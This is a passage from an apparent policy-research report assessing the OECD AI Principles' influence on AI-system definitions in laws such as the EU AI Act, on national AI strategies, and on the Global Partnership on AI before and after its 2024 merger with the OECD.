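The parts of Article 3(1) that did not appear first in an EU draft give one estimate of the OECD's own contribution. They are the basic structure from 2019, the phrase "machine-based system", and the clauses on autonomy and adaptiveness. These two added clauses exclude very little. A system "may" exhibit adaptiveness, so one that never changes after release still qualifies. Autonomy comes in "varying levels", and the definition does not specify a minimum.

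### Which systems fall on either side

If the change of wording had legal effect, one version should cover a system that another doesn't. The answer differs across three ordinary examples. The answers for the OECD's 2019 wording are interpretations of its plain terms, since no court applies the Principles.

| System | OECD 2019 wording | Commission draft 2021 | Article 3(1) with Recital 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
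| A program that generates pictures from a description | Doubtful | Covered | Covered |
| A benefits calculator that applies rules written by officials | Probably covered | Probably covered | Excluded |
| A lender's credit score that uses logistic regression | Probably covered | Covered | Disputed |

A picture isn't obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. Lawyers can argue that the 2019 wording covers image generators anyway because such programs work by prediction, and Parliament's 2023 draft made that argument in a recital. Listing "content" as an output is simpler, and it suits an Act that also has transparency rules for AI-generated content in Article 50. But the Commission had already listed content in 2021, before the OECD did.

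Suppose a welfare office uses a program that pays housing aid to anyone who has an income below a threshold and two or more children. The program probably meets the OECD definition, because *What is AI?* treats rule-following programs as having implicit objectives and describes the definition as covering systems "ranging from simple to complex". It doesn't qualify under the AI Act, because Recital 12 excludes systems that run only on rules people have written. EU ministers had put that exclusion in their 2022 draft, but Parliament's draft lacked it. The EU and the OECD can therefore use the same 33 words and get opposite results. The difference could have considerable consequences, because the Act treats systems that assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk and imposes stricter duties on them.

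The credit score is harder to classify. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that estimates a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will default, from a weighted combination of facts about the person. The annex of 2021 would have covered it as a statistical approach, but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) left its status open to dispute. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* that the Commission had excluded systems based on the method. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties replied in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the exclusion applies only where the method helps with mathematical optimisation, so the law would still cover a regression model that makes decisions about people.

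The law firm Stevens & Bolton quotes a passage from the guidelines, on systems used to "improve mathematical optimisation", that gives the ICCL's reading some support. The guidelines are not binding, as Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes, so the courts have the final say. They may not have to rule soon, because the EU's 2026 amendments include a postponement of the high-risk rules, according to the guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

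Lawyers at Linklaters, writing in Conventus Law's *EU* commentary, doubt that the definition's boundary matters much, because the Act's main duties fall on a few narrow categories of use where the technology is usually sophisticated enough to be AI on any definition. That seems right for systems that analyse faces or screen job interviews. It is less convincing for welfare and credit, where institutions have used simple methods for decades and the stakes for the person are high.

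Experts don't agree on what "infers" means either. Margaret Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher who contributed to Adams and colleagues, argues that the revised wording covers a traditional weather forecast, which computes predictions from sensor readings and the equations of physics. Mitchell also thinks it leaves out Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. *What is AI?*, however, uses Deep Blue as an example of an AI system, because it found good moves by reasoning about how a game might continue. If the drafters' colleagues and a leading specialist can read the word in opposite ways, a statute that copies it is open to the same disagreement.

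### Copies, copies of copies and departures

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. In January 2023 its negotiators were working with a quite different definition, which covered algorithmic systems that perform functions otherwise requiring human intelligence. By December, a month after the OECD revised its definition, their draft contained the new OECD version word for word, according to Trincado Castán. The final treaty keeps it with trivial changes. The switch is good evidence that the OECD's text displaced another one, though the convention binds only countries that ratify it.

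Colorado's AI Act of 2024 also used the revised wording, without the sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness. It listed the outputs alphabetically as content, decisions, predictions and recommendations. A Texas law signed in June 2025 has the same sentence, including the alphabetical list. Its drafters probably took the definition from another state's bill and may never have looked at the OECD's. The OECD would still be the original source, but Texas officials may not have known or cared that the wording began there.

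California's September 2025 law on the most advanced AI models refers to an "engineered or machine-based system" that can "infer" outputs for explicit or implicit objectives. The International Organization for Standardization uses the phrase "engineered system", and the rest is close to the OECD's definition.

Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines "artificial intelligence" and "AI system" separately. It defines artificial intelligence as the electronic implementation of human abilities such as learning and reasoning, wording that doesn't come from the OECD. It defines an AI system as one that infers predictions, recommendations and decisions for given objectives, with varying autonomy and adaptiveness, which combines phrases from the OECD's 2019 and 2023 texts. A Korean vice-minister chaired AIGO, so there was a direct channel between the OECD and the Korean government.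 The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, was another channel. According to Adams and colleagues, it recommended the OECD's definition in comments on a Korean bill in February 2023.

Japan's AI promotion law of May 2025 does not use the OECD's definition, even though the OECD had named Japan alongside the EU as a country whose rules the update would match. The law defines "AI-related technology" as technology that artificially reproduces human abilities such as cognition, reasoning and judgement. Japan has supported the OECD Principles from the start, so even committed supporters evidently can pass an AI law without adopting the definition. This was easier for Japan because its law mostly promotes research and use, so little depends on exactly what counts as AI.

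China's 2023 rules on generative AI also differ from the OECD's definition. They cover models and related technologies that can generate text, pictures, audio or video, without reference to objectives or inference.

### Rival families of definitions

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most of the regulatory and standards definitions derive from the OECD's. Many of them go back to AIGO's paper. The researchers thought this had spread the OECD's ambiguities as well as its wording.

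They also traced many definitions to *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Adams and colleagues link part of the 2018 US defence definition to the same textbook, and Congress passed that definition before the OECD had one. Some of the similarity between AI laws would therefore exist without the OECD, so a law's resemblance to the OECD definition is weaker evidence that the OECD influenced it.

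Adams and colleagues sort the definitions that matter in American law into four lineages, or families with a common ancestor:

- the defence act of 2018, with its five alternative definitions;
- the OECD definition, which leads to the 2020 Act, Colorado's 2024 law and others;
- "automated decision system", from a 2019 bill in Congress that never passed, which asks whether a computation makes or supports decisions affecting consumers;
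- general-purpose AI, from the EU AI Act, for models with many possible uses.

Only one of these four families comes from the OECD. The defence definition remains in use, including in a federal AI law of 2022 and a White House memorandum of 2025. Later state bills on automated decisions borrowed from the 2019 bill, which appeared in April, a month before the OECD adopted the Principles. A single law can also draw on more than one family. The handbook connects California's 2025 law with the general-purpose family, but the law's basic definition uses OECD wording.

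The handbook sometimes gives the OECD too much credit, so it needs checking against the laws themselves. It lists Article 3(1) among the texts that used the 2019 definition, but where the 2019 and 2023 versions differ, Article 3(1) follows the 2023 version, except in the phrase about autonomy. The list also includes Canada's directive on automated decisions. The handbook quotes the directive's definition, which covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers" and shares no distinctive wording with the OECD's. The timing also counts against OECD influence, because the directive took effect in April 2019, before the OECD Council had adopted a definition. Britain's 2023 white paper is on the list too, although it described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, and deliberately avoided a rigid legal definition.

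Colorado has since dropped its OECD-based definition. On 14 May 2026, two months after the handbook appeared, its governor signed a replacement for the 2024 Act, which had never taken effect. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the replacement to complaints from industry and the federal government that the original went too far. Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the new law, told reporters that the old one "was pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

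The replacement regulates "automated decision making technology" that materially influences consequential decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It still covers predictions and recommendations, but the technology must also process personal data, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). Legislators who wanted a narrower law could drop the OECD's definition with no evident downside.

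### From wording to decisions

The OECD's definition almost certainly influenced the wording of the US Act of 2020, the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention. In all three cases the match is too close for coincidence, and legislators or negotiators had another definition available.

Influence on decisions is harder to show. For the EU, the best guide to what would have happened without the OECD is the ministers' text of 2022. That text had already removed the annex, so the OECD can't take credit for the removal. Removing the annex also had legal consequences, because the original draft would have let the Commission extend the list of techniques later without a new law. Boone (2025), in *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act*, argues that the definition should be changed only through the EU's legislative process.

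The ministers' text would still have limited the Act to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Article 3(1) has no such limit. Recital 12 mentions both approaches, but Trincado Castán reads them as examples rather than a closed list. If that reading is right, a future system built in some third way would fall under the Act but not under the ministers' version. Parliament's decision to align with the OECD is the most likely reason for this difference. But the difference may not yet have changed anyone's obligations, because the ministers understood the two approaches broadly and nearly every important AI system today uses machine learning.

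The evidence therefore suggests that the OECD's definition strongly influenced the wording of laws and had a modest effect on one decision, the form of the EU's definition. It doesn't show an effect on the EU Act's bans, list of high-risk uses or fines, none of which follow from the definition. The experts were only partly responsible even for the wording. The US Act contains their own discarded phrases, but in the EU their work is mixed with that of OECD staff, national delegates and the EU's own legislators.

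## Counts and comparisons of national AI strategies

A national AI strategy can follow the OECD AI Principles without repeating their wording, so researchers have mostly counted themes, such as how many governments promise research funding or call for ethical AI. The OECD publishes some of the largest counts, but those published by others tend to be more informative because they include more governments that never endorsed the Principles.

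### The OECD's own figures

In 2021, the OECD published its first report on how governments were implementing the Principles. It drew on meetings of an expert group and on a database that the OECD ran with the European Commission. According to OECD slides about the report, the database held over 600 initiatives from more than 60 countries. A second report, in 2023, used what governments had told the OECD by May of that year and gave examples of policies for each of the ten Principles. The 2024 review followed, then the Index in 2026.

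| OECD source | Who supplies the information | Who classifies it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 and 2023 reports | Governments, plus OECD experts in 2021 | The OECD | Policies and strategies, with examples for the Principles |
| 2024 review | National contact points, and delegates who answered a questionnaire | Contact points fill in a set form; the OECD maps strategies to the Principles | 1,020 initiatives in 70 jurisdictions |
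| Policy Navigator | More than 80 jurisdictions and organisations | Entries follow the OECD's categories | Initiatives by type, status, legal force and Principle |
| OECD.AI Index | Existing OECD indicators and some new ones | The OECD | Component scores between 0 and 1 |
| Citation list | The OECD | The OECD | 15 documents and announcements by other institutions |

An earlier version of the Policy Navigator, *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), covered 69 countries and territories plus the EU. The OECD now counts organisations as well as jurisdictions, so the rise from 69 to more than 80 doesn't necessarily mean that eleven more governments take part.

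In most of these sources, the OECD starts with a policy and looks for the Principle it fits. The Principles are worded so loosely that almost any AI policy will fit at least one, so this matching can show only which Principles attract the most activity. In the 2024 review, the OECD nevertheless concluded that the number of initiatives and their fit with the Principles "demonstrate Adherents' commitment".

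Adherents and the EU supplied 850 of the 1,020 initiatives in the 2024 review, or about 18 each, compared with about seven each for the other 23 jurisdictions. Adherents may really be more active, but they are also richer on average, and their officials have more reason to keep an OECD database up to date.

The review also reported that most adherents saw benefits from endorsing the Principles. It gave the number of respondents for only two questions, about the opportunities and risks of generative AI. Of the 46 adherents, 17 answered one and 7 answered the other. If the response to the other questions was similar, "most adherents" may mean a dozen governments.

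The complaints in the questionnaire are more interesting than the praise because governments had no obvious reason to invent them. Some adherents said they struggled to turn the Principles' values into practical measures, mainly because the text is so general. Others asked for technical standards or help drafting policies. These responses are what one would expect if the Principles had affected the language of strategies much more than the rules and budgets that followed.

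The review does offer one promising sign that the experts' own work had influence. The OECD's Network of Experts helped develop a framework for classifying AI systems, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used in its guidance on managing AI risks. An agency could easily have designed such a framework differently, so NIST's use of it is better evidence of influence than general agreement with the Principles. NIST's guidance is voluntary, however, so it has little effect on what companies must do.

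The OECD organised the Index around the Recommendation's five policy areas and presents it as a measure of both national AI capabilities and progress in implementing the Recommendation. But a country's score depends partly on resources such as AI researchers and data centres, so it doesn't reliably show whether the country followed the OECD's advice. A single edition also can't show whether a country's score rose after its government endorsed the Principles.

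The OECD's list of citations by "government and other institutions" includes few national governments. Seven of the 15 entries come from EU institutions and five from other international organisations, such as the World Bank. Two come from American bodies, NIST and the Congressional Research Service. The last is a report on Korea's labour market that the OECD itself wrote at the Korean government's request. The list is incomplete, since the 2024 review names more governments that used the Principles. The OECD describes the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system as "the most consequential institutional citation in this review", which is probably right.

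### What independent researchers found

For the largest independent comparison, Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched for strategies from 205 countries and territories. They accepted only documents that were strictly about AI and covered a whole country. They found that 95 governments had published one by the end of 2025, then left out texts that they couldn't obtain or that weren't in English. Updated strategies counted as separate documents. That left 74 national strategies, along with regional ones from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. (Faveri works at CEIMIA, GPAI's support centre in Montréal.)

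The researchers read each strategy for its goals, methods and principles, and built a list of codes from what they found. They then reread the strategies and marked each code as present or absent in each one.

| Element | National strategies that contain it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
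| Public consultation | Fewer than 30 |
| Legislation and regulation | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Governments evidently agree about research and, at least in words, about ethics. They agree much less about giving citizens a say or limiting what the state can do. Faveri and Bhasin worry about "ethics washing", in which a government adopts ethical language but does little to act on it.

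In these counts, a strategy with one sentence on ethics gets the same mark as one that sets up a regulator. The figure of 23 covers only strategies that make human rights a goal. Faveri and Bhasin coded rights as an ethical principle separately, so the number of strategies that mention human rights at all may be higher.

Faveri and Bhasin's claim that strategies have become more alike over time is less well supported than their totals. Only three strategies lacked support for research, so at least five of the eight published in 2017 and 2018 must have included it, which left very little room for convergence. The number of strategies per year is also small, ranging from three in 2017 to 18 in 2019, which makes trends hard to distinguish from chance. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge the small numbers and say the causes of convergence "remain underexplored".

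National strategies in Africa matched their regional strategy most closely. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with few AI specialists used the African Union's text as a template. The African Union adopted that text in July 2024, so it could plausibly have been the template for Kenya's 2025 strategy, but not for earlier ones such as Mauritius's 2018 strategy. Egypt was the only African adherent to the OECD Principles in December 2023, so formal endorsement of the OECD's text probably doesn't explain why these strategies were alike.

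*Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) sorts laws and draft laws in the same way. It covers 11 sets of AI rules from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States. It tags every provision with one of more than 70 types of requirement and assigns each type to one of the five values in the Principles. Accountability made up over 40 per cent of the requirements in the EU AI Act and over 30 per cent of those in the American rules. Fairness had its largest share in China, at over 30 per cent. Inclusive growth had the smallest share overall, and its highest share, in the United States, was only just above 10 per cent.

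China has never endorsed the OECD Principles, but its rules fit the five headings. This suggests the headings are broad enough to cover almost any AI law, which makes them useful for sorting laws but poor evidence of influence. Fritz and Giardini also found that governments pursue the same value with quite different rules. To improve transparency, some governments give people a right to information, some require public disclosure and some require watermarks on AI-generated content.

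*No Fate But What We Make*, a doctoral dissertation (Schoch, 2026), used software to compare 37 official documents from the United States, the EU, China and international organisations, dated 2016 to 2024. It compared the documents' wording and meaning separately. The three governments used distinctive vocabularies but increasingly shared ideas about safety, ethics and the need for standards. Schoch calls this "structured divergence".

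If governments had copied an international text, their wording should also have become more alike. Persuasion might lead governments to express shared ideas in different words, but we would also expect this if officials had watched the same technology develop. Schoch's account of timing supports the second explanation. Attention moved from innovation to social effects and then to risk, and Schoch concluded that governments were mostly reacting to the technology. However, there were only 37 documents over nine years, so a few unusual texts could change the results.

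Smaller or less formal comparisons find a similar mixture. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, compared 25 countries' strategies on eight subjects, including regulation, skills and the environment. Most put research and computing power near the top of their priorities. Most also deferred to existing international standards, while a minority wanted to lead in setting standards. This leaves room for international bodies to have influence, though not necessarily for the OECD. LSE Business Review's *How countries write their AI futures* describes another text analysis, which found that governments combine their priorities in more ways than the usual American, European and Chinese models suggest.

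### Why the same pattern fits several explanations

Nearly all national AI strategies support research and ethics, and the OECD recommends both. This does not show that the OECD's experts spread these ideas, because much the same pattern would appear without their work.

Research funding has few opponents, and competition for AI companies gives every government a reason to promise it. A promise of ethical AI requires almost nothing of a government, but a commitment to human rights can require more, since it may restrict the police, the border service or the benefits agency. Governments that acted independently, or copied only the easy parts of one another's strategies, would therefore agree about research and ethics and disagree about rights.

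OECD influence could also produce this result if governments picked the parts of the Principles they liked. But the low count for human rights is mild evidence against strong influence, because respect for human rights is one of the most prominent demands in the Principles. Similarly, the Principles have mentioned protecting natural environments since 2019, yet Radu found that the large majority of strategies promoted AI without considering its ecological impact.

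However, governments may leave these rights out of a strategy because they already deal with them in data protection law, constitutions or the EU AI Act. Faveri and Bhasin suggest a similar explanation for national security, which often has its own strategy.

*Transparency* and *explanation* also have few synonyms. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of governments' public lists of their AI systems, warns that similar lists may reflect similar administrative problems or a limited vocabulary. National AI strategies may resemble each other for the same reasons.

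Other international bodies were giving similar advice at the same time. *Discursive framing and organizational venues* (af Malmborg and Trondal, 2023) used documents and interviews with officials to study AI policy in the Nordic countries, and found that the EU had shaped the agenda by how it framed AI. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, EU policymakers gave their national counterparts a sense of urgency, but the capacity of existing ministries limited what those counterparts could do. Because all the Nordic countries also belong to the OECD, a researcher counting themes could credit either organisation with the result, whereas interviews might help distinguish their influence.

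In *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, Singh, Dua and Shehu looked for clusters among the AI policies of more than 60 countries and international organisations. They argue that ideas now travel upwards and sideways as well as down from powerful states. If so, it will often be impossible to trace a theme that appears in 70 strategies to a single source.

### Strategies older than the Principles

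Any strategy published before May 2019 is too early to have followed the Principles. *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), a report for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, found 18 national strategies by November 2018. Nine had funding when governments announced them, and the other nine were guiding documents without funding.

At least 12 of the 18 came from governments that were adherents by December 2023: Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden. That is about a quarter of the 46 adherents at that date. The United States followed in February 2019 with an executive order on AI. China, India, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates also had strategies by November 2018 but were not adherents.

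The OECD's review found that 41 of the 46 adherents to its AI Principles had a national strategy by January 2024. Most of these governments could have used the Principles when they wrote their first strategy. But many of the largest economies wrote theirs before the Principles existed, and later governments could have copied the French or Canadian strategy as easily as the Principles.

Research or the commercial use of AI received the most emphasis in 15 of the 18 early strategies, and inclusion received the least overall. Dutton sorted the strategies' contents into eight policy areas, including research, skills, and data and digital infrastructure, which are also the subjects of three of the OECD's five recommendations to governments. Officials from several of the countries with these strategies then sat on the OECD committee that drafted the Principles, so the recommendations may partly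 describe what those countries were already doing.

OECD influence is more plausible in ethics. Faveri and Bhasin found notable increases after 2020 in two technical principles, explainability and reliability, and the OECD text asks for something close to both. However, the European Commission's expert group had asked for explainable and robust AI in guidelines published in April 2019, a month before the OECD Council adopted its text. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, so the timing of the increases is no stronger evidence of OECD influence than of influence from the Commission's group or UNESCO.

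### Adherents and other governments

Faveri and Bhasin list the status of every country they searched, which allows a simple comparison between the 46 adherents of December 2023 and everyone else. (The list contains 93 governments with a strategy, two fewer than the total in their text.)

| | Adherents | Other countries and territories |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 46 | 159 |
| Had published a strategy | 45 | 48 |
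| Share with a strategy | 98% | 30% |

The list describes the remaining adherent, New Zealand, as still working on a strategy. New Zealand published one in 2025 and was the last OECD member to do so, as CDO Magazine's *New Zealand Unveils First National AI Strategy to Accelerate Responsible Adoption* (2025) reported. Every adherent on the December 2023 list therefore now has a strategy.

Most of the gap between 98 and 30 per cent probably reflects wealth and administrative capacity. The 159 others include Tuvalu, Somalia and the Holy See. The gap disappears in groups of more similar countries. All 27 EU member states have a strategy, and all but Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus had endorsed the Principles individually by December 2023. All six Gulf monarchies also have a strategy, although only Saudi Arabia is known to have endorsed the Principles, and it did so in 2025, nearly five years after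 launching its strategy. Singapore also had a strategy before it became an adherent.

The contents of the strategies can be checked in a similar way. The list includes 30 non-adherents with strategies available in English, which should all be in the sample of 74. Only six strategies in the sample did not refer to ethical AI, so even if all six came from non-adherents, at least 24 of the 30 must have referred to it. By the same reasoning, at least 27 of the 30 supported research. Agreement on these two themes is therefore wide even among countries with no formal commitment to the OECD.

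Five of the 30 (China, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa) had encountered the Principles through the G20's version. At least 19 of the other 25 mentioned ethics.

Human rights would be a much better test because governments differ on them, but the published total of 23 strategies doesn't show how many came from adherents. If nearly all did, that would be a reason to look harder for OECD influence, although democracies are more likely both to endorse the Principles and to write about rights. Faveri and Bhasin recorded the passage behind every code, so they could count the adherents' strategies fairly quickly.

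Datasets also differ on which countries have a strategy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Mexico and South Africa as still developing theirs, while Faveri and Bhasin count both as finished and Dutton had counted Mexico in 2018. Stanford HAI reports that emerging economies produced more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024. It states that policy diffusion plays "an important role" in the increase but does not test this claim. Its data cover what governments have published and do not show whether they carried it out.

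### A design that could isolate the OECD's effect

No published study seems to isolate the effect of endorsing the Principles or of sending experts to the OECD. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The politics of AI governance* describes a Cambridge project that may eventually help. The project examines how AI policies spread and why governments make firmer or weaker commitments, but no results are out yet.

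Comparing governments with and without a strategy won't work any more, since every OECD member has one. The May 2024 revision of the Principles offers a better opportunity. It added specific points, such as shutdown mechanisms, to a text that governments had already endorsed. Researchers could use it like this:

1. Collect the strategies of governments that published one version before the revision and another after it.
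2. Remove the names and dates, then ask readers to look for the points that the OECD added.
3. Have them look as well for points that were just as topical but that the OECD didn't add, such as national control over data.
4. Compare how much adherents and similar non-adherents changed on each set of points.

If the revision mattered, adherents' strategies should have changed more than non-adherents' on the points it added, but not on other topical points. Without the comparison on other points, a difference could just mean that adherents update their strategies more thoroughly. EU members would need separate treatment because the AI Act affects all of them at once.

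This would still measure the effect of the OECD's text, not of its experts. To study the experts, researchers could compare subjects within the same government. For example, a ministry might have sent someone to the OECD's group on computing power but nobody to its group on AI incidents. If the experts had influence, the ministry's next strategy should follow OECD advice more closely on computing than on incidents. But a ministry that already cared about computing would be more likely to send an expert to that group, so researchers would also need drafts of the strategy from before the appointment.

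Small numbers would limit any such study. Suppose it covered ten adherents from outside the OECD and 30 similar non-adherents, and 30 per cent of the non-adherents added a given point. About 65 per cent of the adherents would have to add it for the difference to exceed two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The study could detect a large effect on wording but would probably miss a modest one.

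## Insider accounts and evaluations of the Global Partnership on AI

Insiders can describe what went on inside an expert network and whether officials read its work, which counting themes in national strategies can't show. However, they usually have a position to defend. GPAI is well suited to this approach because its members restructured it after only four years, and at least one insider then publicly explained what had gone wrong. There is also better evidence for one of its projects than for most that it affected a law.

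### From a climate panel for AI to a partnership

GPAI began as a plan by Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, to create an International Panel on AI modeled on the IPCC, which assesses climate science for governments. The fullest account of what became of the plan is *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary that Brookings, an American think tank, published two months after GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work.

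According to Brookings, both leaders saw the panel partly as a check on the free-wheeling American approach to AI. Every G7 government except the United States supported it at the summit in Biarritz. The Trump administration changed its mind in 2020, hoping to shape the new body and build a coalition to isolate China. The administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change, so the "panel" became a "partnership". It also supported putting GPAI at the OECD and suggested basing it on the OECD AI Principles.

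The change of name from "panel" to "partnership" made GPAI's job much less clear. A panel modelled on the IPCC would review research, but a partnership can do whatever its members agree on, and GPAI's members did not agree on what it should do.

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018 and France in 2019, but the Brookings account dates each a year too early. It also says 44 countries backed the OECD AI Principles in 2019, when 42 did. These errors don't affect its main criticisms, but correcting the dates slightly changes the story. Canada proposed its panel in the same year that the OECD gathered its own AI experts, not a year earlier as the Brookings dates imply. Canada and France, both OECD members, were therefore planning a second expert body while the OECD was still setting up the first.

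### Two founders, little money and no agreed job

Brookings gave three reasons for GPAI's troubles, the first being Canada and France's control over it. The two countries had wanted an independent institution that they would lead, and the support centres in Montréal and Paris gave them oversight of the working groups. The OECD provided only the secretariat. Other member governments had no clear way to contribute to GPAI's substantive work and came to see it as belonging to its founders.

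GPAI's second problem was unreliable funding. Governments can pay dues to an international organisation fairly easily, but they find it hard to fund another government's research centre. GPAI had also attracted members by promising that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover. Brookings estimated that a new international body needs at least five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years.

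The dispute over GPAI's mandate was probably the most damaging. Many experts joined believing they would recommend policy. They had some reason to, since France had told the G7 in 2019 that the body would help propose guidelines for AI. But the United States and some large European countries insisted from the outset that policy belonged to officials with formal mandates, meeting at places like the OECD and the European Commission. GPAI's experts were supposed to supply practical tools for carrying it out. Brookings described the result as frustrated experts and "a dearth of useful outputs".

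This account favours the OECD throughout. It contrasts GPAI's record with the OECD's "proven track record of practical accomplishments" and advises the United Nations to use an existing body instead of building a new one. Andrew Wyckoff, an author of the commentary, had run the OECD directorate that prepared the AI Principles. That role put him in a good position to know what governments said in private, but it makes his judgement of a competitor less reliable. Someone at the OECD would naturally conclude that GPAI's experts should have left policy to the OECD.

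Some of the account is still credible. An OECD loyalist had no obvious reason to invent the American objection to the IPCC's name, and its description of the mandate dispute matches the wording of the original plans. The claim that the outputs were useless deserves more suspicion, because the people who produced them describe them differently.

### The Montréal centre's own figures

The Montréal centre, CEIMIA, supported GPAI's groups on responsible AI and data governance. CEIMIA's *Activity Report*, covering the period up to March 2024, lists 28 projects and 50 outputs, 34 of which it classes as applied. They include a demonstration of technology for sharing data without exposing private details, and a framework for comparing countries' AI rules. Brookings's complaint was about a lack of useful outputs, and these counts don't measure usefulness.

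The centre's funding figures suggest that Brookings was partly wrong. The outside contributions it lists total about $8.6 million, of which Britain and Singapore supplied about $6.9 million. Foreign governments evidently could fund a centre in Montréal that is legally a non-profit organisation. But they paid for particular projects. Singapore, for example, gave $1.5 million for the privacy demonstration. CEIMIA's own seed money came to roughly C$125,000 per project. None of this provides the stable general budget that Brookings thought was missing, so that narrower claim still holds.

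CEIMIA's own reporting provides evidence against it on the question of control. One of its five strategic objectives was to showcase AI expertise from Québec and Canada, and it reported with satisfaction that 56 per cent of its projects involved Canadian participants. This aim is reasonable for a centre with Canadian backing, but another member government could cite it if it suspected that GPAI's working groups served the founders. The members did weaken the two-country arrangement before the merger by appointing a third centre, in Tokyo, in December 2023.

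CEIMIA said that it had met or exceeded its targets, which cover money raised, partnerships, conferences, social media and the adoption of outputs, among other things. The report states, for example, that one year's posts on X received 99,522 impressions. None of the targets measures whether a government changed a law, budget or procedure.

The following year's report has better evidence. CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités*, which runs to March 2025, counts 87 outputs since 2021 and more than 60 organisations that had tested or adopted at least one, though testing is much weaker evidence of influence than adoption. The most relevant output is a guide to help governments decide which of their data to share for AI. The Nigerian state of Jigawa, Türkiye's digital transformation office and Uruguay's digital government agency piloted it. CEIMIA used the pilots to improve the guide but did not report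 that any of the three had changed its rules afterwards.

No government seems to have published an evaluation of GPAI itself. The nearest equivalent, the *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), covers a national funding programme, though its questions include whether Canada has maintained its international profile in AI. That leaves an account sympathetic to the OECD and the annual reports of a centre that needed to impress its funders. These sources agree on more than one might expect, and neither names a national law or budget that GPAI changed.

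### After the merger

GPAI's merger with the OECD in July 2024 followed what CEIMIA called negotiations over the secretariat's future. Brookings expected the merger to fix all three problems by giving GPAI the OECD's steadier budget, its members more say, and its work a direct route into OECD recommendations.

Members now have more control. Their representatives approve the work programme, and a smaller Steering Group prepares proposals between meetings, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Business representatives and the three centres also have seats on the Steering Group. Membership has grown from 44 countries at the merger to 46.

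The members settled the mandate dispute by dividing the work. The OECD co-ordinates policy projects that need consensus, and these carry the GPAI name. The centres in Montréal, Paris and Tokyo run more exploratory, applied projects that are only "associated" with GPAI. This gave governments the arrangement they had wanted in 2020, with policy work at the OECD and work on tools elsewhere.

The centres also remain independent and separately funded, so they still have their old funding problem. CEIMIA's projects have become more Canadian, with 86 per cent having a partner from Québec or elsewhere in Canada in 2024–25. GPAI's new dues of €20,000 from each of 46 countries would raise only €920,000 a year, far below the minimum Brookings recommended. The merged body depends on the OECD's other income and on voluntary contributions.

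The centres created an annual innovation workshop that addresses the complaint that experts and governments wanted different things. Officials describe problems, and experts help turn them into projects. The first workshop, in Montréal in 2023, drew 59 government representatives from 18 countries. The next two were in Paris and Tokyo, and the 2025 Tokyo meeting had participants from 36 countries. The workshop returned to Montréal in May 2026, according to CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). The plan for the centres' associated projects now comes from the workshop. Governments should be more likely to adopt projects chosen this way, though partly because they will have asked for things they already wanted.

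When GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, they praised the merger for building "important bridges between research and AI policy development". The summary of the meeting, published by GPAI (2026), gives no example of a national policy on the far side of the bridge. It does list current projects, and several have since produced something:

- OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), a September paper, used interviews to examine how organisations develop and govern AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with some independence.
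- OECD's *Inside AI risk management* began a series on reports that AI developers submit under the Hiroshima process, a voluntary G7 scheme.
- A toolkit that helps governments to map their AI policies and find examples from elsewhere has gone online.

These are respectable products, and a ministry with few AI specialists might well use the toolkit. But the products resemble what the OECD already produced before the merger. The promised route into OECD recommendations has also not led to a new version of the AI Principles, which were last revised in May 2024, two months before the merger.

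### A detector for every generator

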